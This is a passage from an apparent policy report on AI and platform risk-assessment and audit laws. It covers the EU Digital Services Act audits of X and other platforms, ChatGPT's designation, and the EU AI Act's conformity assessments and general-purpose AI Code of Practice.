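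A law is also less open to legal challenge if it requires companies to report facts, such as test results and descriptions of safeguards, rather than opinions, such as a conclusion that the benefits outweigh the harms. It helps if the law defines the harm precisely and doesn't push companies to suppress lawful content. Filing the assessment confidentially probably doesn't help much.

California's privacy rules are partly open to legal challenge on these grounds, since they make businesses weigh benefits against harms that include embarrassment and stigma. However, the report that the agency can demand leaves out both the benefits and the harms. This makes the report less useful to a regulator, but it probably makes the reporting requirement easier to defend in court.

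An audit duty is less of a problem because the opinion belongs to the auditor. The company has to open its records and, in California, certify that the audit took place, which is a statement of fact. This defense is weaker if the auditor is an employee, whose opinion is arguably the company's own. The court's point about censorship could also apply to an audit if the criteria concerned speech. For example, an audit of whether a chatbot blocks enough "harmful" content would pressure the developer to block more. An auditor whose job is to check the company's risk assessment would also have nothing to check if a court struck down the assessment requirement.

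### Colorado's repealed assessment duty

Colorado dropped its 2024 AI act's requirement for yearly impact assessments of "high-risk" AI systems before anyone had to comply. The state postponed the act's start from February to June 30, 2026, and the AI company x.AI challenged it in federal court. Attorney General Phillip Weiser then said he wouldn't enforce the act while a replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026, so the 2024 act will never take effect, as Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) confirms. The new law, due to start on January 1, 2027, drops the yearly assessments but keeps duties on transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.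 The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

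## The EU Digital Services Act, where platforms assess their risks and auditors check them

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms and search engines must each year assess the harm their services could do to society, and then pay an outside auditor to check whether they complied with the act, including the duty to assess. The companies have published two full rounds of reports and are now publishing the third. Auditors have found many specific failures, such as inaccurate statistics and missing explanations. They have been much less useful on the risk assessments, and have often given no opinion on them when the European Commission, which enforces these rules, was already investigating the company.

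### The yearly cycle

The strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission decides which services qualify. Its list includes Facebook, TikTok, Google Search, AliExpress and Pornhub. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) puts the current total at 28.

The cycle starts with the risk assessment under Article 34. The company must "diligently identify, analyse and assess any systemic risks" from the design or use of its service, in the words that Peers (2026) quotes in *Digital Services Act*. The act names four groups of risks:

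- the spread of illegal content
- harm to human rights
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors and people's well-being

The company must consider how its own systems contribute to these risks. These systems include content moderation, advertising and recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees. It must also assess the risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks.

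Article 37 then requires the company to hire an independent auditor at least once a year and give it access to all relevant data. The auditor checks nearly everything the act requires of the company, from its contact page to its advertising labels, so the risk duties are only a small part of the audit. It grades the company's compliance with each requirement as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and recommends specific measures where it finds a problem.

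The company then replies in an audit implementation report. It can reject a recommendation if it explains why, and otherwise it describes what it has done to follow it. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide yearly revenue for breaking the act, but only if it makes its own finding against the company.

Finally, Article 42 requires the company to publish the assessment, the audit report and the reply within three months of receiving the audit report.

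### What the Commission sees and what the public sees

The Commission gets the assessment months before the public does. X's board adopted its 2024 assessment on August 28, and the company sent the Commission a summary report two days later, according to X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). Regulators can also ask for the supporting documents, which companies must keep for at least three years. The public could not read any assessments until late 2024, when some companies published only their 2023 assessments, according to Bernard's *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* (2025).

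Companies may also remove sensitive information from the public versions. Bernard found that X had blacked out many of its figures on content moderation and that no platform he examined disclosed enough data for outsiders to check its conclusions.

One member of the public tried to get around this by asking the Commission for X's 2023 assessment. The Commission refused because it presumed that disclosure would harm X's commercial interests and the Commission's investigation, according to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*. The Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, later concluded that this was maladministration. She wanted the widest possible access, including to passages X had removed from its published version, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*.

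The case also shows that a regulator can use a platform's own risk assessment when opening an investigation, whereas New York's inspectors have no such document to start from. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission relied partly on X's assessment when it opened its formal investigation of the company in December 2023. The Commission considered that X had failed to assess certain risks diligently.

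### Who does the audits

An auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must agree not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same company under the act for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. It also needs expertise in risk management and the technical ability to audit algorithms.

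These rules are stricter than New York's, but they still leave room for interpretation. In its audit of X, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), FTI Consulting declared that the specialists it had assigned hadn't worked on any X matter for at least 12 months. That declaration covers only those specialists, not the whole firm.

The company also chooses and pays its auditor, which some reformers want to change. Three of the world's largest accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 audits. FTI audited X, and a smaller firm, Holistic AI, audited Wikipedia. Many of the auditors already had business relationships with the platforms, according to *5 Things to Know about the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* (Scott, 2024).

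### Two rounds of results

The first audits, published in late 2024, covered 19 services, and every service except Wikipedia got a negative overall result. A single negative grade makes the overall result negative, so a company that fails one requirement gets the same result as a company that fails 40. Scott reports that the auditors found companies had met more than 85% of the requirements on average.

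By early December 2025, 21 of the 23 services in the second round had published their audits, all but Temu and the pornography site XNXX. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, 19 services got a negative overall result, Snapchat got "positive with comments" and the pornography site Stripchat got a fully positive result.

KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) found that positive grades for individual requirements rose from 72% to 79%, while "positive with comments" fell from 17% to 15% and negative grades fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG does some of these audits, so it isn't a neutral judge of whether they are working. The figures could reflect better compliance or changes in what auditors were willing to grade. For example, X had negative grades on its risk duties in 2024 and none in 2025, because its new auditor gave no opinion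 on them.

### Why the risk duties got good grades

Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* compares the opinions on Articles 34 and 35 in all 19 first-round audits. Most were positive or positive with comments, and only X received any negative opinions. For four services (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok), the auditors issued disclaimers of opinion on these articles.

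The grades were favorable mostly because the auditors checked procedure. The act doesn't define an adequate assessment of, say, the risk to elections, and in 2024 there were no accepted benchmarks. Auditors therefore checked whether the company had a documented process, whether it had linked each risk to a measure to address it, and whether the paperwork matched the act's formal requirements. A company that met these criteria could pass even if it had badly underestimated a risk.

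In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel reports that, for YouTube, EY inspected the criteria and thresholds the company used to score each risk, but the audit report doesn't make clear whether EY questioned them or formed its own view of the risks. EY also stated that it gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in other audits. This is a large exclusion, since recommender systems are among the main things the assessment should cover.

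The companies also supplied many of the criteria. Under its contract with Meta, EY wouldn't give opinions on legal interpretation, so it used Meta's own definitions of vague terms. For example, the act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Facebook defines that as at least seven violations in a year. Holznagel found no instance of EY telling Facebook that one of its definitions was wrong.

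At least three auditors avoided a similar judgment about new features. The act requires platforms to do a new risk assessment before launching a feature that could have a critical impact. Albert found that the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do these assessments, instead of naming any feature that should have had one.

Holznagel argues that auditors have to interpret the act because their job is to assess compliance with the law, not with the company's reading of it. He accepts that different auditors would then disagree, as lower courts do, and thinks this would help settle what the law means. He admits that the Commission's detailed rules on audits are ambiguous, since they tell auditors to define their criteria using information that includes the company's benchmarks.

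He is right that an auditor who adopts all of the client's definitions isn't testing much. But "assess any systemic risks" comes close to the kind of vague criterion that the international assurance standard, ISAE 3000, rules out. Auditors can avoid part of the problem by starting with narrower, factual questions, such as whether a company assessed each of its recommender systems and whether it measured the effect of its safeguards. FTI asked X both questions.

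### X's negative audit and its new auditor

FTI Consulting audited X between March and August 2024, while the Commission was investigating the platform. The auditor gave X two negative grades on the risk duties.

The first concerned how X had analyzed its risks. FTI saw no evidence that the assessments were robust and effective. It wanted a full assessment of each recommender system and of the ways people could manipulate the service. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X had counted this policy only as a safeguard, but FTI said that X also had to assess the risks it creates, since some harmful posts stay online because of it. According to Albert, X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of data-related risks and then failed to produce it.

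The second negative grade was for X's safeguards. X judged them by how much prohibited content users reported after its own systems had missed it. FTI identified no other measure of whether they worked, so X couldn't confirm that they were reducing risk. FTI also objected that X relied on users to state their own age, a check that children can easily get around.

FTI reached no conclusion on whether X had met its duty to keep supporting documents, because it couldn't verify that X had ever created or kept them. It noted elsewhere that it had gathered less evidence in some areas because X considered the information commercially or legally privileged.

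In September 2024, X replied that it did "not intend to implement the auditor's recommendations" on either negative grade. It explained that the Commission was investigating the same duties, that the meaning of the law was uncertain, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. X did act on some easier points, such as repairing its contact page after FTI found that some links led users to the wrong form.

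X then replaced FTI with BDO, another large accounting firm. Of the 19 services in the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors for the second. BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) lists 75 requirements. BDO graded 51 positive or positive with comments. Another 14 covered situations that hadn't come up during the year, so BDO checked only whether X had suitable processes for them. It gave no opinion on the remaining ten because the Commission was investigating them. Those ten included the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, on which FTI had given X its two negative grades.

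BDO still labeled the overall result "negative", though it hadn't given a single negative grade. It explained that the result would have been "positive with comments" without the ten gaps, which were areas it hadn't examined. X therefore got a negative result two years running, although only the other year's auditor had found serious failures.

The two firms also differed on the protection of minors, a duty that BDO did grade. FTI had given X a negative grade, mainly because its age checks were weak, and X had declined to add stronger ones until the Commission published guidance. A year later, BDO graded the same duty positive or positive with comments. X may have improved in the meantime, but the example suggests that the choice of auditor can matter as much as the company's conduct.

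Albert thinks X changed auditors to get an easier audit, and points out that BDO belonged to an industry group that had advised against giving opinions on matters under investigation, so X could predict what BDO would do. The timing is consistent with that motive but doesn't prove it. The act doesn't require companies to keep their auditors, and some other EU laws force companies to change them regularly to protect independence. X's motive matters less than the fact that it didn't need anyone's permission to change auditors. If a company can dismiss an auditor after a bad report, every other auditor has a reason to be lenient.

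In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, but it had not yet decided whether X had violated the risk duties. X later had to submit a plan to fix the violations. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, the plan includes an independent audit of the changes, and X must implement any recommendations in full. This gives the audit more force than the yearly one, where X can instead explain why it disagrees. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, considered the audit measures insufficient, but the Commission accepted the plan after clarifying several points.

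### Disclaimers on matters under investigation

BDO defended its ten gaps by saying that the Commission might have evidence BDO hadn't seen, and that the Commission hadn't told it enough about the reasons for the investigation or the criteria behind it. BDO concluded that it couldn't identify all the relevant risks or design suitable tests. EY had given a similar reason for skipping 14 requirements at Facebook in the first round. The European Contact Group, an industry group, had recommended this approach in many such cases. Albert suspects that the auditors also worried about liability, since the Commission might later contradict a favorable opinion.

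That fear has some basis. FTI found that X was giving outside researchers the access to public data that the act requires, but Scott points out that the Commission had already reached the opposite preliminary view.

Holznagel argues that nothing in Article 37 allows an auditor to skip auditing a duty because a regulator is investigating it, and rejects several possible defenses. Confidentiality could justify removing passages from the public version, but not skipping the work. A lack of cooperation might justify a gap, but EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. Companies have only a limited right not to incriminate themselves, and the auditors didn't invoke it.

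The objection seems stronger than the defense. The standard for giving an opinion is whether the auditor has enough evidence of its own, and no auditor ever has all the evidence that others might hold. FTI showed that an auditor could gather enough on most of X's risk duties without seeing the Commission's files. Auditors who fear contradicting the Commission on the law could still report facts, such as which recommender systems the company assessed and which safeguards it tested.

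The practice also removes the auditor's scrutiny where it would be most useful, because the Commission tends to investigate where it suspects the worst problems. Investigations and appeals can take years, and meanwhile the company may get no independent opinion on the duties under investigation. When Albert wrote, the Commission hadn't formally addressed the issue, though it could settle it by adding a sentence to its audit rules.

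### The limits of financial-audit methods

Even on duties that auditors did grade, their methods may not suit recommender systems. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the human-computer interaction conference CHI, compared four first-round audits: EY's audits of YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG's audit of TikTok. The comparison covered three duties that involve algorithms and apply to all four services.

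| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the service recommends content | EY compared recommendations before and after changing the setting | EY checked that the setting existed and was easy to find | KPMG couldn't get enough evidence that the setting worked all year |
| Show minors no ads based on profiling | EY said the service sorted minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but gave no figures | EY accepted the age that users had stated | KPMG left age detection unexamined because of a Commission investigation |
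| Don't target ads using sensitive data, such as health or religion | EY checked that advertisers couldn't select such categories | EY noted that contracts made others responsible for the data | KPMG tested whether the system blocked ads with forbidden keywords |

In each row, the auditors tested different things under the same legal duty, so readers can't use the grades to compare the services. TikTok also did worse where its auditor admitted that its evidence was limited, while EY gave YouTube a positive grade on age detection without publishing any accuracy figures. An auditor that admits its evidence is weak can make its client look worse than a competitor whose auditor is less candid.

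The audits followed ISAE 3000. Solarova and colleagues list the techniques that auditors using it have inherited from financial auditing:

- **Inspection:** reading documents, records or samples of code.
- **Observation:** watching staff carry out a procedure.
- **Inquiry:** asking people who know, usually managers.
- **Confirmation:** getting evidence directly from a third party.
- **Re-performance:** carrying out a procedure again to see if it works as documented.

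These techniques work well for a company's payment approvals, which will probably work the same way next month unless somebody changes them. A recommender system keeps learning from its users, so a check in March may not reveal much about how it behaves in June. Company documents can also be wrong about what the system does. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment. TikTok's explanation for 34% of the videos it showed them was that they had commented on similar videos.

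The comparison covers only a few duties and uses only the public versions of the reports, so some of the missing detail could be in confidential annexes. Solarova and colleagues also couldn't verify that the auditors had done the checks they described.

### Testing how the algorithm behaves

Solarova and colleagues propose adding "algorithmic auditing", in which a tester creates simulated users, has them use the live service and records what the service shows them. This is a third-party evaluation rather than an audit, despite the name.

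Their example tests whether a platform shows minors ads based on profiling. The tester sets up two groups of accounts, one with stated ages of 14 to 17 and the other 18 to 25. The groups have the same mix of genders, countries and interests, such as beauty, gaming and fitness. Each account first searches for and watches videos about its assigned interest. It then uses the service for up to an hour a day for perhaps 20 days, while the tester counts how many ads match that interest. If the minors' accounts don't get significantly fewer matching ads than the adults' accounts, Solarova and colleagues would conclude that the platform is profiling minors.

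This rule needs improvement because its result can depend on how many ads each group sees. Suppose 30% of the ads shown to adults match their interests, compared with 20% for minors. If each group sees 50 ads, chance could easily explain the gap, so the platform fails. If each group sees 1,000 ads, the gap is statistically significant and the platform passes, even though it treats minors the same way in both cases. Passing also doesn't prove that the platform isn't profiling minors, because 20% may still be a higher share than they would see without profiling.

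A better test would compare minors with each other. The tester could give some a history of gaming videos and others a history of fitness videos, then show both groups the same new videos. If the gaming group gets more gaming ads, the platform is probably using their history.

Solarova and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Testers have to build separate software for each platform, simulated users don't behave much like real ones, and other researchers have had trouble replicating such tests. The method also can't check whether a company keeps its documents or gives its compliance staff any authority. So it can only supplement the existing audits, but it is useful because the tester doesn't depend on the company's account of its own system.

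### What readers learned from the audits and the assessments

Scott found the first audits more useful than the first assessments. The assessments contained little that companies hadn't already published in their policies and terms of service. The audits went through the act article by article and identified specific problems. For instance, auditors found that Facebook and Instagram had misreported how many accounts they suspended for illegal content, and that Apple had been slow to remove apps that failed its verification process. The companies agreed to fix these problems.

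Albert and Holznagel think the audits mostly checked procedure. Both views can be right, because they concern different duties. The audits were informative where the act requires something an auditor can count or look up, but readers learned little about the quality of the risk assessments, which was supposed to be the center of the system. Holznagel still finds some value in the audits, because the public couldn't otherwise see how companies define the act's vague terms.

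The assessments hadn't improved much by the second round. *From First to Second Iteration* (Civil Liberties Union for Europe and European Partnership for Democracy, 2026) rated the reports on Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, LinkedIn, TikTok and X on how they treated elections and public debate. It used four criteria, such as how well a company examined the risks of its own design, and a five-point scale from "very weak" to "very strong". No company scored above the middle of the scale on any criterion.

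The reports scored lowest on whether an outsider could tell if the safeguards worked. Meta's were rated "very weak" and the rest "weak". The companies listed many measures but gave no starting figures, no measurable results and no reasons for choosing one measure over another. This lack of outcome data matches what FTI found inside X. It is also harder to dispute than some of the ratings, which come from advocacy groups with firm views about how algorithms harm democracy.

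They also found that companies mostly blamed risks on "bad actors" who misuse the service, rather than on its design. X's 2026 assessment takes a similar approach. The Commission is investigating whether X's chatbot, Grok, generated sexual images of people without their consent. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), X acknowledged that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but mostly treated the risk as coming from content made elsewhere.

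Companies can also leave things out of their risk assessments. Bernard noticed that YouTube's 2025 assessment has a section on hate speech but doesn't mention that YouTube had removed gender identity from its hate speech policy. An auditor could easily catch such omissions by listing the year's policy changes and checking whether the assessment covers them.

Regulators could help by setting clearer standards. *From First to Second Iteration* criticizes the Board for Digital Services because its first report on systemic risks described what companies were doing without judging it or setting benchmarks. The Commission did publish guidelines on the protection of minors in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their practices with them. The guidelines aren't binding, but auditors can learn from them what the regulator expects.

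Even a clear audit finding doesn't force a company to change. In the 2026 round, Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and gave Pornhub a negative grade on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Only the Commission can follow such a grade with a fine. By December 2026, its fines under the act totaled €870 million, according to *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026), and it had just asked for comments on how well the act is working.

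### What OpenAI must do now

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) reports that OpenAI has four months to comply. The duties therefore start around the beginning of January 2027.

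OpenAI must first assess ChatGPT's systemic risks and take measures against them. It must also hire an auditor, publish transparency reports, give researchers access to data and keep a public database of the ads it has started to show in ChatGPT.

The public may have to wait a long time for the results. The Commission designated X in April 2023, X's first audit report arrived in August 2024, and the first round of reports came out late that year. If OpenAI follows the same timetable, the Commission will get its first risk assessment in early 2027, the auditor will finish around the start of 2028, and OpenAI won't have to publish either document until about spring 2028. ChatGPT could change a lot by then, so the published assessment might no longer match the product. OpenAI could avoid this by publishing earlier than the act requires.

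It's also unclear how much of ChatGPT the assessment must cover. The designation rests on the search function, but many people use ChatGPT without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", which Article 34 would require OpenAI to assess. Even if it doesn't, they say, the assessment should look at how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources, and how this affects elections, public health, minors and the visibility of news publishers.

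A narrow reading would leave out some of the most serious concerns about chatbots, such as what they say to a suicidal teenager who never triggers a search. Google has already added such risks to its 2026 assessments, including unhealthy relationships with chatbots and the use of AI by people thinking about suicide. OpenAI has separate duties under the EU AI Act for the models behind ChatGPT.

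## The EU AI Act, mostly self-assessment with some outside checks

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, has one set of rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as hiring software, and another for the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. In both cases, the company that makes the AI assesses its risks. Makers of some high-risk systems also need a certificate from an outside body. A voluntary code for the most capable models calls for outsiders to test them. However, no auditor has to check whether the developers of these models met their legal duties, whereas the largest online services are audited this way every year.

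The high-risk rules haven't started yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Rules | Start |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 |
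| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

A system already on the market when the rules for it take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the system is meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on August 2, 2030. A vendor could therefore release a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same version to private employers for years without an assessment. The exemption gives vendors a reason to launch early, though most software probably changes too much to stay exempt for long.

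### The maker's risk assessment

The European Commission's *Article 9*, from its online edition of the Act, describes a process that continues for the system's whole life. The maker must:

1. identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended
2. estimate those risks, including under foreseeable misuse
3. look for further risks in data collected after the system goes on sale
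4. take measures against the risks it has identified.

The maker should remove risks through better design where technically feasible, add safeguards against the rest, and give users the information they need. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or who decides, so in practice the maker decides. The maker must at least test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds it set in advance.

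Article 9 covers only risks that the maker can reasonably reduce through design or better information, which may leave out some harms to society. For example, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) notes that when several decision-makers share a model, they tend to reject the same people. A maker could argue that it can't fix this by redesigning its own product.

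### A hiring tool that its maker certifies

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. It realizes the software might mark people down for career gaps, which would hurt mothers. Before testing, it decides that women must reach the shortlist at at least 90% of the rate for men. The first test gives 82%, so the company stops using career gaps as an input, tests again and gets 93%. It also warns employers in the instructions not to reject anyone on the score alone.

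The next step is a conformity assessment, the EU procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. Hiring tools go through a version called internal control. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, this version "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body", meaning an outside certifier. The company checks its own quality management, technical documentation and development process against the Act. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark found on many European products, and registers the tool in an EU database. A regulator can ask for the documentation later, but no outsider has to see it before the tool goes on sale.

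The AI Act requires an AI system's maker to consider a wider range of risks than New York City's hiring law, but the maker can do all the tests itself. The New York law requires an independent auditor to do the test, which measures only race and sex bias. Having independent auditors test for the wider range of risks would be better than either approach.

The AI Act requires more than New York's law does of companies that consider themselves exempt. A maker can decide that a system in a listed area isn't high-risk because it does only a minor task, such as converting résumés to a standard layout. The maker must document this decision and register the system, and regulators can demand the document. The 2026 amendments removed the summary of the maker's reasons from the registry entry, but inspectors can still use the registry to find companies to question.

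Chatbots are harder to classify because a customer can use one to rank applicants even if the developer did not intend it. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission's draft guidance advises makers of multi-purpose systems to exclude high-risk uses consistently in their documentation, marketing and contracts. Otherwise, the high-risk duties apply to them.

### When a biometric system needs a notified body

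A notified body is a certification organization that a national authority has approved to assess products. Among the uses the Act lists, only biometric systems can require one. These systems identify people remotely, sort them into categories such as ethnicity, or infer their emotions. (The Act also bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons, so an employer probably couldn't use the interview software from California's example in the EU.)

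A company that sells stadium cameras for recognizing banned fans, for example, can choose between internal control and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonized standards, which are technical standards the EU has endorsed. It needs a notified body if no such standards exist or if it has applied only part of them. If the EU has published a standard with a restriction, the notified body must check the restricted part. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" to fill a gap in the standards.

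The notified body reviews the company's quality management and technical documentation. It can examine the data used for training and testing, and it must run its own tests if the company's aren't good enough. As a last resort, it can get access to the model. It then issues a certificate or explains why it refused, and afterwards it periodically audits the company's quality management.

This comes close to an independent audit, and a bad result has a stronger effect than under any of the other laws discussed so far. The company can't sell the cameras without the certificate, whereas X could reject its auditor's recommendations and keep operating.

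The weak point is that the company usually chooses and pays the notified body. There are two exceptions:

- **Systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions:** a public regulator does the notified body's job.
- **Systems built on the maker's own general-purpose model, or that form part of a very large online platform or search engine:** where these need an outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for it and delegates the work to a notified body, under the 2026 amendments. The maker still pays, but the notified body acts for the Commission, which can take the job away if it does poor work.

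The Act most clearly requires a notified body when no harmonized standard exists. Once a good standard is available, the company can assess itself instead. This seems like a poor reason to drop outside checks, because auditors do their best work with clear criteria, and a clear standard makes their checks cheaper and more consistent. The EU may have reasoned that a clear standard also makes a company's self-assessment easier for regulators to check later.

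The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, including hiring and credit scoring, but must first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Notified bodies would also need new approvals, because biometric systems are the only listed use covered by the amended Act's list of specialties.

### AI inside other products, and systems that change

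AI in a regulated product, such as software that looks for tumors in scans, goes through the assessment procedure for that product. If the medical device rules require a notified body, it checks the AI requirements at the same time. Some product laws let manufacturers skip an outside assessment if they apply harmonized standards. Manufacturers can still skip it for products with AI if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Notified bodies approved under the product laws can also assess the AI if that approval covered certain requirements on their independence and competence, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act by January 28, 2028.

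Any high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning, changes that its maker described in the original documentation don't count as substantial modifications. A hiring tool could retrain every month without a new assessment if it stayed within the limits its maker had described. This is more practical than constant recertification, but how much a system can change without reassessment depends on how broadly the maker describes the changes. For most listed uses, no outsider reviews that description in advance.

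### The user's assessment of fundamental rights

Article 27 requires some organizations to assess a high-risk system before they use it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, the duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain other systems. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives banks and insurers as examples of the last group, which in practice means companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council would have to assess a hiring tool, but a private employer that doesn't provide public services wouldn't.

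For example, a bank that wants to use credit-scoring software must describe:

- how and how often it will use the software
- who could be affected and how it could harm them
- how staff will oversee the software
- what the bank will do if something goes wrong, including how customers can complain.

The bank may notice problems that the software's maker missed. The maker might have tested its scores on a national sample, while the bank knows that many of its customers are recent immigrants with short credit histories.

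The bank must report the results to a national regulator using a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. It can reuse parts of the data protection assessment that EU privacy law may already require. Public bodies also put a summary in the EU database. Nobody has to audit the assessment. But *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, a legal analysis of the duty for public bodies, argues that Article 27 is a minimum and that national authorities can demand more.

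National regulators will enforce most of the high-risk rules, and many governments have been slow to prepare. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that only eight member states had told the Commission about their central contact point for AI regulation by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

### What the most capable models require

The Act's other track applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines this as risk that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

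Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* sets out. Other duties include reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft.

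The article is only a few paragraphs long, and most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Meta declined when the code came out, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. According to *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonized standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Under the 2026 amendments, following a code creates no legal presumption of conformity, whereas following a harmonized standard does.

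Under the code, a developer first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a frontier AI framework that includes the levels of risk it will accept. For each model, it then follows these steps:

1. **Identify the risks.** The developer must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other systemic risks.
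2. **Write scenarios.** It describes how each risk could lead to harm.
3. **Analyze the risks.** It tests the model, gathers other evidence, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is.
4. **Decide whether the risks are acceptable.** It compares the estimates with its own limits and leaves a margin for error.
5. **Act on the decision.** If the risks are too high, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back, and then assess it again.

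The second step may be weak. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. A developer can test thoroughly for the scenarios it wrote down and still miss the most important one.

### What goes to the AI Office and what the public sees

The developer describes the results in a Model Report, which it normally sends to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. The report covers what the model can do, how the developer tested it, which safeguards it has, and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also describe conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold, so the regulator knows what to watch for.

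The developer must update the report if it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety has materially weakened. For its most capable models, it must usually send an update at least every six months. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the developer decides which changes are material.

The public gets much less information. Under the code, a developer needs to publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The developer can remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It could also publish nothing and argue that publication wasn't necessary.

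### Why the outside tests aren't an audit

The code asks developers to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as one that has already gone through the process. It can also do so if it searched early for suitable evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. In that case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

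The first exception makes sense for a smaller version of an existing model, although the developer does the comparison itself. The second is more worrying because few organizations can test for risks such as biological weapons. It could therefore apply often, and most easily to the risks that hardly anyone besides the developer can check.

Even when outsiders run the tests, their work is third-party evaluation rather than an audit. They don't have to check whether the developer followed its framework or told the AI Office about every failed test, and they don't have to sign an opinion on whether the developer complied with Article 55. Their report usually goes into the Model Report, and the developer still decides whether to release the model.

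A compliance audit would be harder here than for a stadium camera because the criteria are unsettled, but an auditor could still check facts, such as whether the developer ran the tests it described.

### The AI Office's powers and first requests

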